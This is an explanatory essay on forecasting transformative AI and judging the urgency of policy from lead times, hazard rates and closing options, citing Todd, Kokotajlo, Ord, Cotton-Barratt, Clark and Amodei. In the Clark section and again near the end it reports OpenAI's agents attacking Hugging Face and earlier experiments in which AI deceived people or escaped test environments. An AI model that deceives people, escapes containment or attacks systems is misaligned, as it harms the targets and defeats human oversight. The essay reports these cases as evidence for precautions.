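This is an improvement because a company could measure today's uplift with a good experiment, while nobody can measure how long a horizon will be enough. Kokotajlo also finds it reassuring that time horizons, uplift and revenue all lead him to roughly the same date. That agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the key numbers for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already thought.

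### When chips and researchers run short

Todd's main argument for the years around 2030 is based on limits to growth in computing power and research labour, not on a threshold. Rapid growth in both has made AI improve quickly, but he holds that neither can keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI will be able to sustain its own progress, by generating revenue for more chips and doing more of the research, or progress will slow.

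Todd's strongest example is the chip supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced production capacity. Until now, the supply of AI chips could grow much faster than total chip production because TSMC was shifting capacity from mobile phone chips. After one more doubling there will be nothing left to shift, and growth will depend on new factories. These need lithography machines that only ASML can make, and Todd thinks ASML may be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power will grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.56, a year, compared with 3 today. A tenfold increase, which now takes about two years, would then take more than five.

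Research labour may run short a little later. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can grow tenfold many times before it runs out of talented people to hire. Since discoveries get harder, a constant workforce would make slower and slower progress. Todd estimates that if growth in computing power and the workforce both slowed sharply, progress that now takes two years could take five to seven.

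Investment in 2026 fits this argument so far. If the five largest American technology firms kept doubling their spending every year from the $380 billion of 2025, they would spend about $12 trillion in 2030, more than a third of American output. That is hardly possible unless AI has already made the economy much larger. Electricity is also a limit, but it is less certain when AI would reach it. Todd cites estimates that AI will use between 3.5% and 8.4% of American power in 2028. At the low end, AI's power use could grow more than elevenfold before it reached 40% of the supply, and at the high end less than fivefold.

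None of this confirms the slowdown, which Todd doesn't expect before 2028. The revenue figures give some reason to think it will come later. Revenue growth rose from threefold in 2024 to 5.5-fold in 2026, and companies that earned trillions could pay for a great deal of new capacity. By comparison, TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years. The companies could also pay two or three times as much for electricity, which is a small part of the cost of running AI.

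Critics mostly dispute that growth in these inputs will lead to AGI. If AI can't learn long, ill-defined work as well as it learns mathematics and programming, it may stall before 2030 however many chips there are. 80,000 Hours (2025) cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks that the current approach is flawed and that AGI needs new ideas. The timing of those ideas might depend little on the supply of chips, so the chance of AGI might not fall after 2030. Todd replies that a new source of progress has appeared every year or two while the inputs were growing, most recently reasoning models and agents. This is decent evidence that more resources lead to new ideas, but it comes from only a few cases, all from a period when resources were growing fast.

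### Turning the argument into yearly odds

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Todd's argument implies that the hazard rate for AGI is unusually high now and will fall in the early 2030s. To get the chance that the event has happened by a certain year, one multiplies together the chances of getting through each year without it:

chance by year n = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

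Assuming no major pause, Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance that neither happens. He says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" means through 2029, the hazard rates below come close to his odds. The 4% rate for the years after 2035 is only an illustration.

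| Years | Hazard rate | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 16% | 29% |
| 2029 | 16% | 41% |
| 2030–2035 | 11% a year | 71% |
| 2036–2045 | 4% a year | 80% |

Todd writes that the yearly probability of AGI "decreases substantially" if AI cannot contribute to AI research by 2028–2032, but his own odds imply a drop of only about a third before 2036. This is easy to miss because the chance that AGI arrives in one particular year falls much faster, from 16% for 2027 to 6.5% for 2030, mostly because AGI may have arrived already. Someone who reaches 2030 without AGI should still expect an 11% chance of it that year, so she should not relax.

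Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, expects a steeper drop. In August 2026 he gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These imply a hazard rate of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year afterwards.

### How far the forecasters have moved

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Lifland expected a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than the Automated Coder, in 2030. The group has since changed its dates several times. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 they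 had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

Both medians moved by about a year and a half in three months. Some of the shift came from new models, which had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, but part of it came from Kokotajlo's new threshold, which reflected a change in his view of what the trend meant. Anyone who had built a five-year plan around "late 2029" would have had to revise it within months.

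The group also compares its scenario with actual events, which few other forecasters can do because few have written anything so specific. By August, AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The scenario was less accurate about politics. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group found no sign of that.

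Since August, the group has forecast dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some members had assumed this and others had not, so their earlier medians were not all forecasts of the same thing. Because of the condition, a three-year delay imposed by a government would not prove the forecasts wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates for AGI. The median was 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. In July 2026, Metaculus had a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

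| Forecaster | Event | Latest date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Slightly before mid-2028 | AI goes as fast as is feasible |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Slightly before mid-2030 | AI goes as fast as is feasible |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Todd | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | More likely than not by 2035 | None stated |
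| Institute's superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

Much of the 22-year spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could replace programmers years before it met the institute's definition of AGI, which requires beating a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel then has to agree that it has done so, which could take longer still. The institute's dates also assume that the panel will agree before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. The median expert gave only an 80% chance of agreement by then, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and the median without that assumption would be later than 2050.

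The experts also disagree about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues report that in an earlier round, a quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. 80,000 Hours described AI in October 2026 as having already solved one of these problems, which suggests that the lower group was much too cautious about mathematics. Todd made a similar mistake in August 2025, when he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached the top of its hardest tier by September 2026. These errors are a good reason to distrust late dates for mathematics and programming, but a weaker one for work whose results are hard to check.

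### Forecasts that stay twenty years away

In a 2015 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about AI. Forecasters tended to expect human-level AI within 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they wrote. The experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues warn that the dataset is small, but it is still one of the few long records of AI forecasting.

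A predicted date that keeps moving later does not by itself show that a forecaster is biased. If the hazard rate is 4% every year, the median is always 17 years away, and saying "in 17 years" is just as reasonable in 1990 as in 1970. If the hazard rate falls, the median date moves back faster than time passes. In the example based on Todd's odds, the median at the start of 2027 is the middle of 2031. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, the new median is the end of 2035, even though every hazard rate is exactly as forecast. Critics would accuse the forecaster of changing her date to avoid being proved wrong, so she should publish both dates at the start.

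Recent forecasts don't follow the old pattern of always putting AGI twenty years away. Metaculus forecasters put AGI about 50 years away in 2020 and about six years away in July 2026. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys put machines that can do every task 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. That pattern can't explain why the predicted dates moved earlier. Forecasters could still be overreacting to a few impressive years, as many investors do in a boom.

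### Medians and self-fulfilling dates

A median divides the probability in half and may not be the most likely year, though readoften take it for the year in which something will begin. In the example, the median is 2031, but the most likely year is 2027, because the hazard rate is highest at the start, when the event cannot already have happened. Readers can misread *AI 2027* in a similar way because its title contains a year. Lifland told AXRP that the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that detailed hypotheses are useful even when each is unlikely. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 11%.

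A published date can also change what happens. Moore's Law, the best-known example, began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip. It became a timetable for the whole industry because every company expected its rivals to keep to it. Short AI timelines may likewise come true because they attract money and staff. They may also alarm governments into slowing AI down, which would make a good forecast look wrong. Heavy investment is therefore weaker evidence for an early date than it seems, since many of the companies that spend the most also publish the most ambitious dates.

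Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo read the data as showing a doubling time of about three and a half months for coding uplift, but he used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher who thought growth was slower. That was sensible for him, but it makes agreement between him and Lifland weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

### Does naming a year assume that AI is inevitable?

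Some critics object to dating AI's arrival at all. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AGI to transform society rely less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. Such people have to believe that machines can be intelligent and that we could recognise their intelligence, that history will keep following its past patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The "strong" version of the view treats the transformation as certain, and the "weak" version treats it as probable.

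In the early twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and generalised this into a law of acceleration for technology and even for thought. He assumed that growth had no limit and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics who fit curves to history have done no better. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of the singularity, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption. He assumed that the limit was near and expected adoption to level off at about 72% of people, but it has since passed 90% in the United States. Neither man could have learned from the curve alone whether his assumption was true.

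Fisher and Severini also doubt that surveys can justify a predicted date. Bostrom used expert surveys in *Superintelligence* to avoid arguing from exponential curves, but about 68% of the people surveyed came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. Many may have already held the beliefs that the surveys were supposed to test.

The charge is fair against anyone who says that AGI will arrive in 2029 whatever people do, but it is much weaker against a forecast with stated odds and conditions. Extending METR's trend from 2026 to 2028 also assumes far less about the constancy of history than extending coal output by 120 years, and the forecaster will soon find out if she was wrong. But Fisher and Severini's most practical point still holds. If governments and companies believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do, and their race may bring it about.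 A forecaster can avoid encouraging this by saying that her date depends on nobody choosing to slow down, which reminds readers that they have that choice.

### Stating a range

A forecaster who wants to replace a single year with a range could proceed as follows:

1. Name the event, and say whether it is a capability, its wide use or its effect on society.
2. State the conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown and no war over Taiwan.
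3. Give the dates by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.
4. Include the chance that it never happens, or doesn't happen this century.
5. Say what evidence would change the dates, and when the next review is due.

With the example's hazard rates, and 4% a year continuing after 2045, the 10% date is August 2027, the 50% date is mid-2031 and the 90% date is about 2062. The range is very lopsided, so "2031, give or take four years" would badly misrepresent it. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reason for such long tails is that computing power and research labour grow more slowly in later years.

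A planner may also need a forecast that accounts for a possible deliberate slowdown. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of one, and that it would cut the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029 from 41% to 10%. Her overall chance is then 0.7 × 41% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 32%. She should publish all three inputs so that a reader who disagrees about the chance of a slowdown can replace the 30% and keep the other two.

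## Judging urgency from lead times and closing options

The urgency of an action is the loss from delaying it. To calculate that loss, one needs the action's lead time, which is the time from the decision to start until the action works, and the date when the action stops being useful.

### Why the start date does not show urgency

Even if transformative AI has already begun, there may still be time to act. Suppose it began with ChatGPT in 2022, and a government wants better unemployment insurance in place before AI causes mass layoffs. If the layoffs come in 2033 and the new system takes three years to build, the government can start as late as 2030.

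The start date of transformative AI can be years away and still be too soon for necessary preparations. Suppose transformative AI begins in January 2030, and a treaty on dangerous systems has to be in force by then. If negotiations take five years and start at the end of 2026, they will finish almost two years late.

### The calculation

1. Name the action. "Prepare for AI" has no lead time, but "hire 50 inspectors who can test AI systems for dangerous abilities" does.
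2. Estimate the lead time, including the months it takes to get approval, recruit people and fix early mistakes.
3. Estimate when the action stops being useful. This should be a set of dates with probabilities, and it may come well before transformative AI does.
4. Work out how likely the action is to be too late if it starts now, and how likely if it starts in a year.

The cost of waiting then follows:

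cost of a year's delay = (chance of being too late if you start in a year − chance if you start now) × harm the action would have prevented

For example, a government in January 2027 might be considering two measures, one that takes six months and one that takes three years. It thinks there is an 18% chance that both will stop being useful during 2027, a 12% chance for 2028, 12% for 2029 and 6% for 2030, which leaves 52% for later years or never. These round numbers are close to the odds in the earlier example based on Benjamin Todd's estimates. The government also assumes that each year's chance is spread evenly across the year.

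If the measures lose all their value at once, starting a year later raises the six-month measure's chance of being too late from 9% to 24%, an increase of 15 percentage points. The three-year measure's chance rises only 6 points, from 42% to 48%. If each measure would prevent $100 billion of harm when finished in time, the expected cost of a year's delay is $15 billion for the six-month measure and $6 billion for the three-year one.

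The quick measure is more urgent because a delay matters only if the opportunity ends between the two possible finishing dates. For the three-year measure, the opportunity would have to end during 2030, and the probability of that is only 6%. If it ends before 2030, the three-year measure will be too late even if the government starts today. However severe the harm, a measure isn't urgent if it is certain to be too late.

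Options can also close gradually. A rule on how companies may use AI, for instance, becomes less useful as more of them build their business around the practices it would ban. Suppose each measure loses a third of its value on the date in question, and another third on each of the next two anniversaries. The order of urgency then reverses:

| Expected share of the measure's value lost | Six-month measure | Three-year measure |
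|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss, start in January 2027 | 9% | 42% |
| Sudden loss, start in January 2028 | 24% | 48% |
| **Cost of delay** | **15 points** | **6 points** |
| Gradual loss, start in January 2027 | 3% | 30% |
| Gradual loss, start in January 2028 | 11% | 40% |
| **Cost of delay** | **8 points** | **10 points** |

The three-year measure becomes more urgent because it can now do some good even if its value starts falling before it is ready. Another year's delay removes a third of that value if the decline begins in 2028, 2029 or 2030, and there is a 30% chance that it will.

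A gradual loss also gives warning, if somebody notices it. A government that waited for the first drop in value before acting would still get two-thirds of the benefit of the six-month measure, but none of the benefit of the three-year measure.

The formula leaves out any good the measure would do in the meantime, so it understates the harm of delaying a measure that would already be useful today. It also treats the lead time as known, but large public projects often overrun. If the three-year measure takes four years, it has a 48% chance of being too late even when started immediately.

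### The case for acting early

Some kinds of work gain value the earlier people do them. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from 2014, gives four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting:** People who find out sooner that they are working on the wrong problem waste less effort.
- **Self-improvement:** A researcher who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 45, and the same goes for an organisation that becomes better run.
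- **Growth:** Money and movements can multiply. Toby Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** Some work has to happen in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra builders can't start on the tenth floor before the ninth exists. Ord was least sure about this reason, because he didn't know how many years ahead such work had to begin.

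Ord weighed these against nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will look like. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have moved on to another. He thought that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. So he recommended mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that.

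That decade ended in 2024, so his argument for postponing research on AI is weaker now. He relied on surveys that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. Early forms of the systems that might become dangerous also now exist, so researchers can study them directly.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues for giving extra attention to the possibility that AI arrives early, even if it is more likely to arrive late. He observes that many people will have a chance to work on a risk that comes late, but only those alive and working now can reduce one that comes soon. Extra work on a neglected problem also tends to achieve more. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he suggests, each doubling of effort adds about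 the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, so each added researcher helps about ten times as much in the smaller group.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = P × N × R

P is how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival. N is how relevant today's work is to the early case compared with the late one. R is how much work the late case will eventually receive compared with the early one. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate all three, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one, even though his colleagues thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

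That result depends heavily on R, for which five people gave answers from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the lowest answer makes work on the early case less than half as valuable as work on the late case, and the highest makes it almost ten times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done today attracts more work later, and there work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. He thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded only that early scenarios might be getting too little attention.

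His "early" period runs until 2035, and many forecasters now consider arrival by then much more likely than his colleagues did. If P were 1 instead of 0.22 and nothing else had changed, both models would favour the early case, by factors of 15 and 3. But many more people now work on AI safety, so the other estimates are out of date too, and these factors are less reliable than the direction of the change.

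Another argument for acting early is that preparing too soon does less harm than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues describe this argument in their review for RAND, a synthesis of other people's arguments. Language models drafted the review under the direction of human researchers. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may spread without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing laboratories that it could use anyway.

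They also point out that this argument can justify almost any precaution. A $1 billion measure would be worth taking if it had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $10 trillion disaster, and nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably. The harm of doing too little may also be much easier to notice than the harm of doing too much, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

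Sarma and colleagues therefore look for actions that help whether AI arrives early or late, and sort the rest by how much they depend on timing:

| Action | When to start |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government, tests of AI systems, international forums | Now, whatever one expects |
| Research, training and computing infrastructure | Now, and without stopping and starting as forecasts change |
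| Safeguards against dangerous abilities | When tests show the ability, on plans that assume the earlier plausible dates |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When economic data show the effects, using systems built beforehand |
| Aggressive near-term safety requirements | Only if one expects AI to arrive soon |

The row about workers shows why lead times matter. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more money, but portable benefits and larger retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration. If it also waited to build those, workers would go through the worst years without them.

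### The case for waiting

The main reason to wait is that people will know more later. In the example above, the three-year measure has a 58% chance of being ready in time if the government starts now and 52% if it waits a year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge would make the measure at least 12% more effective (58 ÷ 52 = 1.12). For the six-month measure under a sudden loss, the required improvement is about 20%. Better knowledge could easily improve a badly understood policy by that much, so waiting may still be better even when the risk of delay is high.

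Early rules can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs favour large companies over new ones, and that restrictions could block defensive uses of AI. A rule that costs every developer $1 million a year would take half the revenue of a company that earns $2 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. This could leave fewer developers in the market, each with more power.

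American export controls on chips may be an example of an early measure that does harm later. They may slow China's AI companies in the short run. But Ord points out in the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that by 2035 it will have had 13 years to do so. The same policy could help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and backfire if it arrives in 2035.

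A middle course between waiting and acting fully is to shorten the lead time of a later response. If a government drafts a law and hires its inspectors in advance, it might cut the time needed from three years to 18 months. In the example with a sudden loss, that lowers the chance of being too late from 42% to 24%, without committing the government to rules it might regret. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his company supported transparency laws, chip export controls and the collection of data on jobs partly to make a fast reaction possible later. He now considers these measures insufficient.

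Acting early also risks false alarms. If someone warns of a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of next year, nine out of ten such warnings will be followed by nothing, even if the odds are exactly right. Ord says most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects such complaints about *AI 2027*, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. Officials could then ignore further warnings from the same people in 2035, when those warnings might matter most.

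Cotton-Barratt had seen that fear of embarrassment could also lead people to prepare too little. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, it almost certainly won't, and people will later think the chance was never real. Few researchers want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. A good answer to both problems is to publish the odds along with the warning, and to prefer measures that would be useful anyway, such as a testing laboratory, which helps find ordinary faults even if it never finds a dangerous system.

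### Whether the present is unusually influential

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill raises a broader doubt about acting now in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He asks how much good people can do by spending their resources directly today instead of saving them for later generations. If later generations will have better opportunities to do good, a donor should invest her money and leave it to them.

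One of MacAskill's two main arguments against thinking that ours is the most influential time resembles the objection to Holden Karnofsky's "most important century". If there will be a million centuries, showing that ours is the most influential would take extraordinarily strong evidence. MacAskill doubts that the evidence is strong enough, partly because people easily persuade themselves that they live in special times.

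He also argues that influence seems to have grown as people learned more. A rich merchant in 1600 who wanted to help people in the distant future would have known very little about how to do it. The merchant might have done better to invest the money and let someone with more knowledge spend it later. People in 2400 may think we knew just as little.

In a reply to the online essay, Ord objected to treating all centuries as equally likely in advance. If the decisive event can happen only once and nobody knows how likely it is in each century, it should be more likely to happen early than late. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, puts the chance of a first occurrence at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n periods without one. If civilisation has lasted about 100 centuries, the chance for this one is 1 in 102, almost 10,000 times as high as one in a million. But this reply works only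 if influence depends on a single event of this kind. If influence grows steadily with knowledge, the most influential century could still be very late.

A donor only needs to compare today with the dates when someone might actually spend her savings, so this doesn't have to be the most influential century of all. Suppose $1 million grows by 3% a year after inflation. In 20 years it becomes $1.8 million, so waiting looks better if opportunities stay equally good. But if there is a 60% chance that the best opportunities disappear by then, the expected value of waiting falls to about $720,000, less than the $1 million she could spend today. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest for money that can be saved for a very long time, and much weaker for a regulation that will be useless unless someone writes it before 2032.

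The size of the harm also depends on what happens after the present danger. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high estimate of the risk to humanity tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simplified model where humanity has a 20% chance of dying out every century, it survives four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. If the risk is 1% a century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because survivors face the same risk again in the next century.

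The result is very different if the present is a "time of perils" that will pass. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Removing this century's risk then raises the expected number of centuries from 800 to 1,000, a gain of 200. Anyone who says that the next few years matter more than everything afterwards should therefore explain why the risk would fall so far after those years. Someone who aims to protect people alive today has less need for such an explanation, because that aim is worthwhile even if later generations face their own dangers.

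### A portfolio for early and late arrival

Ord's advice is to plan for the whole range of credible dates. He describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in March 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dividing the probability by American presidential terms gives:

| Term | Chance that such AI arrives |
|---|---|
| The current one | 28% |
| The next one | 35% |
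| The one after that | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have the wrong plan 65% of the time. Kokotajlo has some of the shortest timelines of any well-known forecaster, yet his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's 80% range for transformative AI is even wider, from 3 to 100 years.

A minister isn't entitled to choose whichever date suits her just because the date is uncertain. Ord compares such a choice to that of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A sensible mayor would prepare an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupted soon. She would also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take years but might save the town if it erupted later.

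The same reasoning supports some slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from its first plan to having real influence, and he thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes sooner. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once assumed he had no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that worry too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI comes first.

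This calculation can mislead if the quick project would address a more neglected problem. Suppose the book is worth 10 units if it comes out in time and a short project is worth 7. After the 20% discount, the book is worth 8, which is still more than the short project. But if so few people are working on early scenarios that the short project is worth 50% more, its value rises to 10.5 and it becomes the better choice. Ord accepts this and thinks neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

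He recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society give it too little weight, while people who already work on making AI go well may give it too much. Individuals don't all have to divide their time between early and late arrival, as long as the community as a whole doesn't prepare for only one date. An engineer who can fix a security flaw this month should probably do that, while a young official who could run a ministry in ten years should probably stay in government.

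A plan for late arrival also shouldn't assume the world will look as it does now. Ord notes that by 2035, different companies may lead the field, and high unemployment could make voters much more willing to restrict AI. A proposal that no politician would support in 2026 might be popular by then, so somebody should work out its details beforehand.

### Clark's "small number of years"

In his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, Jack Clark said both that the singularity had begun and that people still had time to act. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he estimated this time at a "small number of years". These claims are compatible, but that estimate is too vague to show how urgent any particular action is.

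The day before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026), Clark had said he wanted AI companies to develop and share technologies for slowing AI down, and had called for common rules built on existing ones such as the EU's AI Act. He gave no lead times. The AI Act took more than three years from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, so three years is a reasonable guess for a new law. A technical measure that companies already know how to build might take one year.

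| Length of the window | One-year technical measure | Three-year law |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | Has to start within a year | Already a year too late |
| Three years | Has to start within two years | Has to start at once |
| Five years | Has to start within four years | Has to start within two years |

All three lengths are a "small number of years", yet they imply that the law is hopeless, extremely urgent or fairly urgent. Clark's claim would be much more useful if he named the event that closes the window and gave odds for when it will happen. Without those details, his warning mainly supports measures that are quick or would be useful anyway.

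His evidence that the window is open comes from recent accidents. In WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), he says the threat to the world is not here today, but that there have been "warning shots". His main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Earlier experiments had shown that AI could deceive people or escape from test environments, and now such behavior had occurred outside the laboratory. This is good evidence that some precautions are overdue, but it is little help in estimating how many years remain, because an accident in 2026 is consistent with a window of either two years or ten.

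### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei's request is easier to test because he has estimated both how long legislation can take and how soon powerful AI could arrive. In June 2026 he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would probably exist if current trends continued for only another year or two. If "several years" means three, a law that Congress began working on in June 2026 would be ready in mid-2029, one to two years after powerful AI arrived between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

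In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for an extra year or two, which is about right by his own figures. Two extra years would move the arrival of powerful AI to between mid-2029 and mid-2030, just late enough for the law. One extra year would be enough only if powerful AI arrived at the end of his range. If Congress took four years instead of three, even two extra years might not be enough.

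A slowdown would most help measures that take a long time. In the earlier example with a sudden loss, the three-year measure has a 42% chance of being too late. Pushing every closing date back by one year lowers this to 30%, and pushing them back by two years lowers it to 18%. The six-month measure gains much less, because its chance of being too late is only 9% without a slowdown. If a government responds to a one-year slowdown by starting its three-year measure a year later, it loses the gain, and the chance of being too late is 42% again.

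The slowdown also has to cover every company that could build powerful AI. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, argues that companies worried about their unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. Clark answered that Anthropic had done so several times, but that one company acting alone can't remove the pressure on the others. He didn't say when Anthropic had slowed down or for how long. Sacks is right that a company can always reduce the danger from its own systems. But if the leading company is six months ahead and pauses for two years, its rivals will overtake it after six months, so its pause delays powerful AI by six months at most.

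Companies therefore need an agreement, which would also take time to reach. They would have to decide what to limit and how to check compliance, and Clark admits that no third party can yet verify what Anthropic says about itself. If reaching an agreement takes a year, it may come too late to affect AI that arrives in the middle of 2027. An agreement that slows every company equally would also protect those already ahead, including Anthropic. According to Infobae, Anthropic's revenue had just risen by 45% in one quarter, to $16.8 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to have outsiders set the terms of a slowdown, but it doesn't solve the timing problem. If legislation takes three years and powerful AI is one or two years away, either AI has to arrive later or governments need measures that take effect much faster than a new law.

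## Using triggers when the change is gradual

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a specified action. It lets a government prepare a measure now and use it as soon as the condition is met, without first agreeing on when transformative AI began. The government has to fix the condition early because people will probably disagree about what the evidence means once it arrives.

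### Why no single moment may convince everyone

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, argued that nothing short of AGI itself will convince everyone that AGI is close. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only three of eight groups of three did. If students in groups had reacted as readily as students on their own, at least one student would have reacted in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

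Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed because they didn't want to look frightened. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that leaving won't look foolish.

He gave two main reasons why AI will have no such alarm. The first is that even the leading experts often can't see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Most other people knew less than these men about how close the work was.

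People can also dispute how much any achievement shows about AI progress. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess took less general intelligence than they had thought. The first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a sceptic can usually reply that the task was easy after all.

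Yudkowsky correctly predicted that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, James Barrat and Gary Marcus drew opposite conclusions about whether people still controlled AI. But Yudkowsky also expected embarrassment to keep people from calling AGI close until very near the end. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were announcing that AGI or the singularity had arrived, so either embarrassment restrains people less than he thought or the end is very near.

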